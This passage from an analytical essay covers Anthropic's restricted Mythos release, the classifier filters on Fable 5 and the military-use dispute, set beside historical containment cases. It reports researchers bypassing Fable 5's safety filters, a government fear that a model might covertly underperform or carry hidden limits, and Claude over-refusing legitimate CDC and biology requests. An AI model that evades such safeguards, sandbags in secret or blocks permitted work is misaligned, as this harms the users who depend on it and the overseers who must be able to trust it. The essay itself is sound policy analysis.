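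In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the strategy behind the measures. Anthropic tries to stay at the frontier so that other companies will copy its safety practices, but he argues that this also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts its own interests, but says that at other times it does not.

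It is also unclear whether the delay changed anything. A reader replying to StanislavKrym wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader thought an employee would expose a fake pause. Anthropic's embedded evaluators may be able to find out how the company used the time, but the METR assessment suggests the public might not see all of their evidence.

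## Claude Mythos and restricted access in 2026

In April 2026, six weeks after dropping hacking from its safety policy, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at hacking. For two months, only organisations Anthropic chose could use it. The company then released a successor to everyone, with filters, but switched that model off three days later in response to a US government order.

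### A model for defenders

Many flaws in software go unnoticed for years because finding and exploiting them takes rare skill. On 7 April Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

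Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Under this programme, called Project Glasswing, they would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar one. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay. Hampering competitors was probably not the main purpose of restricting access, since Google competes directly with Anthropic, although OpenAI was not among the named partners. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to release equally capable models once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous output.

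*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that a handful of outsiders gained access to the model on the first day through a contractor's environment. They had reportedly used it ever since, though not for attacks, and still had access about two weeks later. David Lindner, security chief of Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies could probably use the model. He also concluded that China must have gained access, but gave no evidence.

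This breach was less serious than the leak of Meta's LLaMA because the outsiders could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off. But a developer can do that only if it knows who is using its model, and the group apparently went unnoticed for about two weeks.

### From 2 June to 9 June

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that a public release would need highly robust safeguards, which the company and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop". Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

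Seven days after announcing that nobody had adequate safeguards, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the Glasswing partners and is modestly better at hacking. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ mainly in their filters. Anthropic had thus released a slightly stronger model than Mythos Preview, which it had been withholding from the public.

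At the launch, Anthropic said it had been improving its safeguards for months and that they were "now robust enough for a general release". Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at the company, gave the same reason to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks, and had not found one, but the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

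Most of this work must have been well under way on 2 June. Anthropic may have been unwilling to promise anything before the last results came in, but it has not said which results arrived that week. Its own wording suggests that it may instead have made the safeguards strong enough and decided that customers could put up with imprecision for a while. On 2 June it described the challenge as making safeguards "both strong and precise enough". The safeguards it released a week later were strong but deliberately imprecise, and they stopped many harmless requests. Penn told Fortune that the company wanted to make the model available "in a safe manner as soon as we could".

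Anthropic also had financial reasons to hurry. It had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before the release, and it charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its next most capable public model. Nothing published shows that money decided the date. Anthropic had said in April that it would release such models when its safeguards were good enough, and it declared that condition met, whereas it had simply dropped its promise to pause in February. But Anthropic set the condition, ran or commissioned most of the tests, and decided when it had passed.

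### The filters and their cost

The filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model produces. They look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to train a competing model on Fable 5's answers. If they detect either, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch.

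Filtering is difficult largely because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A programmer looking for a flaw to repair may word the request exactly as a thief would. Anthropic therefore sets the filters to block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

According to Anthropic's early figures, the filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. That could still affect many honest users. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in 10,000 is malicious. A million sessions would then include 100 malicious ones, and filters that acted in 5% of sessions would interrupt 50,000. Even if they caught all the malicious ones, 99.8% of the interrupted sessions would be harmless. An answer from a weaker model is at least less of a nuisance than a refusal.

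The filters also affected users unevenly. Most would never have noticed them, but biologists found that most requests in their field went to the older model. Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer such errors over time (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, and acknowledged that the policy hurt its relations with customers.

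### The export-control order

On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed it came in a letter from the Commerce Department.

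The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had bypassed Fable 5's filters and used the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic responded with a version of the marginal-risk argument. It tested other companies' models and its own weaker ones, and found that many could identify the same flaws. This use of the argument was fairly careful because it compared one specific ability across named models that people could already use. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in getting Fable 5 restored.

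Anthropic also objected to the government's standard, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if one narrow weakness justified recalling a model, every frontier developer would have to stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The letter had given no details of the security concern.

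Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company said that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined both the old and new safeguards and thought they were extremely strong.

The government first let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the conditions that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out in a letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and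 to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

In 1945 the US government overruled atomic scientists who wanted more restraint, whereas in 2026 it overruled a developer that thought its own restraint was sufficient. The order may have protected the public from a real weakness, though Anthropic's comparison suggests the weakness was small. It also cut off the people who were using Mythos 5 to repair software. The first American organisations to regain access waited two weeks, and foreign ones waited longer. Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to have its own AI.

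### Was the danger overstated?

Some experts had doubted the danger since April. Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, pointed out that Anthropic had switched off a protection in one demonstration that real software would have. He added that downloadable models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than other recent models. OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". Academics had made much the same complaint about OpenAI and GPT-2 in 2019.

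In June the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme a "fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He thought Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

On 22 May, Anthropic had already explained its silence in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By convention, people who find a flaw keep the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to protect themselves. Anthropic does publish a coded fingerprint of each finding, so that anyone can check the details against it when the company later releases them. This is a good answer to the demand for immediate disclosure, although outsiders have to wait months to check the company's claims.

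Independent tests support Anthropic on some points. AISI built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended network.

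On 13 May AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. If the two models were equally good, Mythos would still lead by at least that much about 18% of the time with only ten attempts each. The newer Mythos also finished a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

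Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains much of the disagreement. An attack involves finding a flaw and then writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend in AI progress, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was no better than GPT-5.5.

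Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was a large advance at finding flaws. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but the organisations were also spending far more to look for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, had already run several AI tools on it, and Mythos found only one further flaw, of low severity.

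Schneier therefore had a reasonable case about finding flaws, but Anthropic was right that the model could do much more with them. A model's danger in the wrong hands comes from its ability to exploit flaws, so the restriction had a sound basis even if the publicity was excessive.

### Flaws found, flaws fixed and time gained

By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Many of these were in the partners' own products, where outsiders cannot easily follow what happened next. The public record is better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two.

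| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers patched about three. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some reports will be false alarms. But Anthropic's models had produced nearly 38,000 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

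In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: the 90-day period had barely begun, the count missed some repairs, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason has weakened with time. The third looks correct, since some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Companies that repair their own code did better. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws it found in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

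Claude's severity ratings are also probably too high. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the programme. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Outside firms' earlier reviews for Anthropic had confirmed only 62.4% of the flaws that Claude rated that highly. Counts of such flaws that rely on Claude's own ratings are therefore probably 60% to 80% too high. Garrity also found that the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's summary gave 421. He works for a company that sells data on software flaws, but anyone can check the ledger.

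How much time defenders gained depends on which rival one counts. GPT-5.5 had equalled Mythos Preview's first result on AISI's main simulation by 13 May, five weeks after the announcement, although the newer Mythos was ahead again by then. A comparable downloadable model took about five months to appear. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, so even five weeks was enough to fix one that Anthropic reported promptly. But most flaws had not yet been checked, so more reviewers and maintainers would probably have improved security more than a longer restriction.

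### Wider access, and other restricted models

On 6 October Anthropic opened its most capable models to more security professionals, who can apply for one of three tiers of access according to their work. The Glasswing partners moved into a tier called Specialized Access. An application process is fairer than a list of companies that Anthropic picked, and it reaches smaller defenders. But each new user is another possible source of leaks, as Lindner had warned in April. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the best tools, and restricting access on that scale would depend much more on monitoring users than on choosing them. Anthropic became stricter with the general public, and in November it paused releases of new frontier models until its filters improved.

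OpenAI also restricted a model in late June, limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delaying its full public launch because the US government had asked it to. Altman posted that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". President Trump had signed an order that month inviting developers to offer their most powerful models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, but the government had just shut down a competitor's models, so OpenAI had a strong reason to agree.

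Google announced on 30 September that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). All three leading American developers had now held back a model within six months. This reduced each developer's risk of losing business by doing so, since customers could not simply go to a competitor for an unrestricted equivalent.

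On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on weaknesses in cryptography, this time restricting a discovery instead of a model. Each company had made its discovery while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, so the warning would be hard to dismiss as marketing.

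Project Glasswing is only a limited guide to this case, because the maintainer of a program can usually repair a flaw with one patch, while a weak method of encryption has to be replaced in every system that uses it. By making the announcement, the companies also revealed to rivals that there was something to find and that an AI model could find it. Georgy Flerov, by contrast, had to infer the American bomb project from physicists' silence. Leaving out the names of the algorithms makes the search harder, but perhaps not by much for a developer with a similar model.

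## AI companies' limits on military use

Six weeks before Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview, it clashed with the US government over limits on what a customer could do with a model it already had. Google had adopted similar limits eight years earlier and later dropped them.

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. Several thousand of its employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year.

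Pichai then published AI principles pledging that Google would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. That October, Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so the pledge may not have cost it much.

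The pledge bound only Google. Other contractors carried on with Maven, and the data-analysis company Palantir later supplied its main software.

In February 2025 Google removed the list of things it would not build from its AI principles. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, another senior executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development". They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that would, among other things, support national security. Google kept a general promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

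The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. In explaining the change, Hassabis and Manyika focused on who would have the technology. They did not suggest that AI weapons or surveillance had become less dangerous. The employees whose protest led to the pledge had no formal power to keep it in place.

OpenAI had made a similar change in January 2024, when it removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons.

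### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic later made versions for them called Claude Gov. The most detailed account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

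By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection, and offensive hacking. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which broadly means letting AI kill without a human decision. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had accepted these limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

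That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put similar wording into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both dangerous and essential.

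Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the department wanted. The government then imposed four penalties. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the two supply-chain designations relied on different laws.

| Penalty | Effect | Court ruling |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's order, 27 February | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some to phase it out | Agencies could not lawfully carry it out (August) |
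| Hegseth's order, 27 February | Barred anyone who does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic | Unlawful (August) |
| Designation under a law first passed in 2010, 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Unlawful (August) |
| Designation under a 2018 law, 3 March | Excluded Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for it | Lawful, by two votes to one (September) |

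Anthropic told the court that these measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It knew when it refused that Hegseth might designate it a supply-chain risk, so the two limits were more than marketing.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. Altman said the agreement reflected similar principles on domestic surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. In a memo to employees that later leaked, Amodei called the reported safeguards "safety theater". How much such principles add depends on their wording. A supplier that only requires the department to obey existing law is asking for something the department must do anyway, and the protection disappears if the law changes.

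### Who should decide?

The government's argument begins with accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, and the law already limits what the military may do. If a supplier can forbid something the law allows, unelected executives are deciding part of the country's defence policy. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in CGTN, 2026). Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, adds that a company should not become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

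Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, gave two reasons for taking the risk of a veto seriously. He said Anthropic's leaders had offered in December 2025 to allow exceptions to their limits, but only if the department called them in real time to ask. He also said an Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

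If Michael's account is right, the first objection is serious, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. The second is weaker, because Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

Anthropic argued that it did not want to direct military operations. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the two limits on different grounds. Anthropic had concluded from its testing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people.

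He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain many scattered facts about a person that reveal little until they are combined. Analysts could combine them for only a few people, but an AI model could do it for millions.

Anthropic also thought the department had an easy remedy. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers, and the company's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the department could simply not buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

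The government's argument is a good reason for the department to choose a different supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do. But the argument does not justify barring a defence contractor from using Claude in its civilian work, and the department's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised that order.

Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. A developer usually knows more than its customer about how its model fails, but it has no special authority to decide how much privacy Americans should have, which is a question for Congress. Until Congress acts, Anthropic's limit may still do some good, but the department can use another company's model for the same work.

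### What a supplier can see

Anthropic could not enforce either limit technically. Once it hands a model to the department or a main contractor, it cannot change the model, switch it off or see what users ask. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. If the military used Claude to watch Americans on a large scale, Anthropic would probably find out only from a contractor, a whistleblower or the press.

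Inside a classified system, Anthropic therefore has little more technical control than a company that has published its model's weights. It has a contract with the customer, but the contract is of limited use if Anthropic cannot tell when the customer breaks it.

The same facts undermined the department's original case. In the memo that justified the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates to the model. In a filing quoted by Law & Crime, Anthropic accused Hegseth of abandoning a "demonstrably false premise" and claiming instead that the company might secretly build limits into a future model before delivering it.

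The new worry has some basis, because developers shape a model's behaviour in training. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped resolve the problem. Nobody showed that this was deliberate. But a military user might not notice if a model did a task badly instead of openly refusing it.

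Anthropic replied that it cannot update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The department gave the court no evidence that this testing was inadequate, though no test can rule out every hidden behaviour.

### Why the courts disagreed

On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond. The 2010 law concerned covert sabotage by an adversary, but Anthropic had stated its objections openly. Any developer's model is hard to see inside, and Lin found no specific reason to think Anthropic would tamper with its own.

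The government's behaviour also suggested that it did not fear sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth designated Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, officials discussed working with the company on Mythos.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on the 2018 law, refusing in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

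On 25 September the judges upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

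The judges disagreed partly because they were applying different laws, but they also differed on how much evidence the government needed. Lin wanted a specific reason to expect sabotage, while the Washington majority accepted the department's prediction. The majority's approach is understandable when a hidden flaw could kill people and might escape testing. But it also means that a developer that openly refuses a use on moral grounds can be suspected, because of that refusal, of planning to prevent the use secretly.

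On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

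In late November the request was still pending. The department could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's other business with contractors and civilian agencies. Anthropic could at least challenge the decision in court, unlike the scientists whom the government overruled in 1945 and 1950. It has kept its two limits, but they may not have prevented either use, because the department has other suppliers.

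### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The military could still use Claude during the six-month phase-out. It confirmed that it had used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

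*Newsweek* reported in November that Maven, the project Google had left, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir's Maven software reportedly used Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

The cause of that strike is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings, and nobody had shown publicly that Claude helped to select the school. Amodei told an interviewer in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His answer is plausible because Anthropic can see little of its models' military use.

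Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. But a thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Officers didn't necessarily spend 86 seconds on each target, since many can review targets at once and they may have prepared some long before. Still, human approval is a weak safeguard unless the people giving it have time to check the software's output.

If a person approved each strike, Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare probably did not apply. The military could therefore have used Claude to help choose the school as a target without breaking the contract. Google's 2018 pledge covered AI weapons whether or not a human approved each attack. Google employees had objected to Maven when the software was only labelling objects in drone footage.

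## What the cases share and where they differ

The nine cases include fifteen separate limits, because five of the cases cover more than one.

| Case | Limit and means | Who could break it | How long it held | What ended or kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists | Fission results, 1939: secrecy | Any laboratory studying fission | A few weeks | The Paris team published |
| Atomic scientists | Fission results, 1940: secrecy, run through journals | Any American physicist or editor | About two years | The government took it over |
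| Atomic scientists | Hydrogen bomb, 1949: advice not to build it | The president | Never took effect | Truman overruled it |
| Nuclear code locks | Built-in lock | Anyone with the code | Since 1962, with gaps | The president gained control and gave up no weapons |
| Recombinant DNA | Moratorium | Any laboratory in the field | About seven months | Safety rules replaced it, as planned |
| Edited embryos and mirror bacteria | Embryo editing: appeal to wait until conditions were met | A skilled laboratory with a fertility clinic | Less than four years | He Jiankui defected |
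| Edited embryos and mirror bacteria | Mirror bacteria: appeal not to build them | Nobody yet | Since 2024 | Nobody has been able to test it |
| GPT-2 and LLaMA | GPT-2: staged release | Several research groups | Almost nine months | OpenAI lifted it after others had caught up |
| GPT-2 and LLaMA | LLaMA: restricted access | Every approved researcher | About a week | The weights leaked |
| OpenAI's structure | Profit cap | OpenAI, if regulators did not object | Six and a half years | OpenAI removed it to satisfy investors |
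| OpenAI's structure | Nonprofit control | Staff and investors, by leaving | Since 2019, at least in law | Two attorneys general insisted on it |
| Promises to pause | Anthropic's conditional promise | Anthropic's board | Two years and five months | Anthropic dropped it, citing competition |
| Claude Mythos | Restricted access | Anthropic, its partners or an equally capable rival | About two months | Anthropic released a successor with filters |
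| Military use | Google's weapons pledge | Google | Six years and eight months | Google dropped it, citing competition |
| Military use | Anthropic's two contract limits | The military, without Anthropic seeing | Since 2024 | Anthropic accepted the loss of business |

### How the limits ended

Eleven of the fifteen limits have ended. Builders lifted or dropped six of them, defectors broke two, governments took over or overruled two, and a leak ended one. The most common ending was a builder's change of mind, although people who argue about containment focus mostly on leaks and defectors.

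Three of those six limits were temporary from the start: the biologists' moratorium, the staged release of GPT-2 and the restriction on Mythos Preview. The other three had no end date. OpenAI dropped its profit cap when investors wanted it gone, and Anthropic and Google cited rivals when they changed their limits. These open-ended limits lasted between two and seven years, but for most of that time the companies probably gave up little by keeping them.

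A limit's duration is therefore a poor measure of its success. The seven-month moratorium did what the biologists wanted, whereas the code switches on Minuteman missiles restricted nobody for years. Everyone has complied with the appeal against making mirror bacteria, but only because nobody can make them.

### Conditions that helped

Nuclear code locks had almost every advantage. One government owned the weapons and wanted the locks, few organisations could build a bomb, bombs need materials that are hard to make, and the armed forces could punish disobedience. Because these advantages were all present at once, this case can't show which one mattered. Comparing pairs of limits that had a lot in common is more informative.

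Two comparisons suggest that outside enforcement matters a great deal. The clearest is OpenAI's restructuring, in which the company wanted to loosen two limits at once. The attorneys general of Delaware and California defended the nonprofit's control, which survived, but let the company drop its profit cap. The
second comparison is embryo editing before and after He Jiankui's imprisonment. The 2015 appeal carried no penalty and failed within four years. Since He went to prison, no further births have become publicly known, although the technique has improved and companies now want to sell it.

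The physicists' secrecy plan failed in 1939 but worked in 1940, when war had made them more willing to take part and left fewer people to persuade. It also relied on a non-physical bottleneck, since a few journal editors handled most of the important American papers.

A limit is protected against defectors when few parties can do what it restricts, but the party that set it can still change or remove it. OpenAI removed its profit cap and Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause, which no other party could have done for them.

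Anthropic's new policy, which no longer included its promise to pause development, took effect on 24 February 2026, but two days later the company refused to lift its limits on military use, at a possible cost of billions of dollars. One explanation is that Anthropic would have lost its place among the leading developers if it had paused, while losing a customer cost it only money. Competition may therefore weaken limits on developing a technology faster than limits on particular uses of it. Google's pledge is a counterexample, since it limited uses and Google still dropped it, citing competition.

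Governments can also work against restraint. Truman overruled advisers who opposed building the hydrogen bomb, and the Department of Defense punished Anthropic for keeping its limits. Involving a government therefore strengthens a builder's limit only if the government agrees with it.

### Does containment almost always fail?

Suleyman and Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave*, make a much broader claim than these cases could support. They write that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use and eventually spreads widely, and they call this a "seemingly immutable law". Suleyman (2024) repeats the claim in *Containment for AI* without the "almost". He gives the examples of the printing press and the car. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and around 1,000 50 years later. Carl Benz had sold only 69 cars eight years after inventing the automobile, but a little over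 a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines.

Suleyman considers nuclear weapons "at best a very partial and uneasy exception", because thousands of warheads remain, more states want them, and there have been many accidents and close calls. In *From the Page* (2025), an excerpt from the book, he adds that the people who designed the bomb had as little power to prevent nuclear war as Henry Ford had to prevent car crashes. He is right about the scientists, who had lost control of the bomb before anyone used it, but he is less convincing about the weapons. Only nine countries have them after eighty years, while the printing press spread far more widely.

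The law is also partly circular. A technology becomes foundational by spreading, so a list of foundational technologies will contain very few that people stopped early. The examples also show that technologies spread, not that people can't control them. Suleyman's own idea of containment is to keep a technology safe and controlled, not to stop it. Aeroplanes are on his list of things that spread everywhere, yet governments license the pilots and certify the aircraft. *AI's Wave*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, predicts that professional historians would find its picture of technology arriving in waves simplistic.

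Whether a past attempt failed can depend on how long it needed to last. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment* paraphrases Suleyman's book as counting Tokugawa Japan's resistance to foreign technology among the attempts that failed in the long run. Maas lists the same government's firearms ban as a restraint that lasted 250 years. Both descriptions can be true, because a ban of that length fails if the aim is to keep a technology away forever, but it would be a great success for anyone who wanted time to make AI safe.

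The writer Kevin Kelly reached a conclusion close to Suleyman's. The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition* describes his search for large-scale bans on technologies over the past 1,000 years. He found about 40, concluded that they only postpone a technology, and made a chart showing that newer bans are shorter. But the chart includes only bans that have ended, which biases it badly toward short ones. Suppose ten bans began 50 years ago, five ended after 10 years and five are still in force. The five that ended lasted 10 years on average, but the average for all ten is at least 30. The bias is worst for recent bans, because one that began ten years before Kelly made the chart could appear on it only if it had lasted less than ten years. Newer bans would therefore look shorter even if bans were lasting as long as before.

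### Technologies that nobody built

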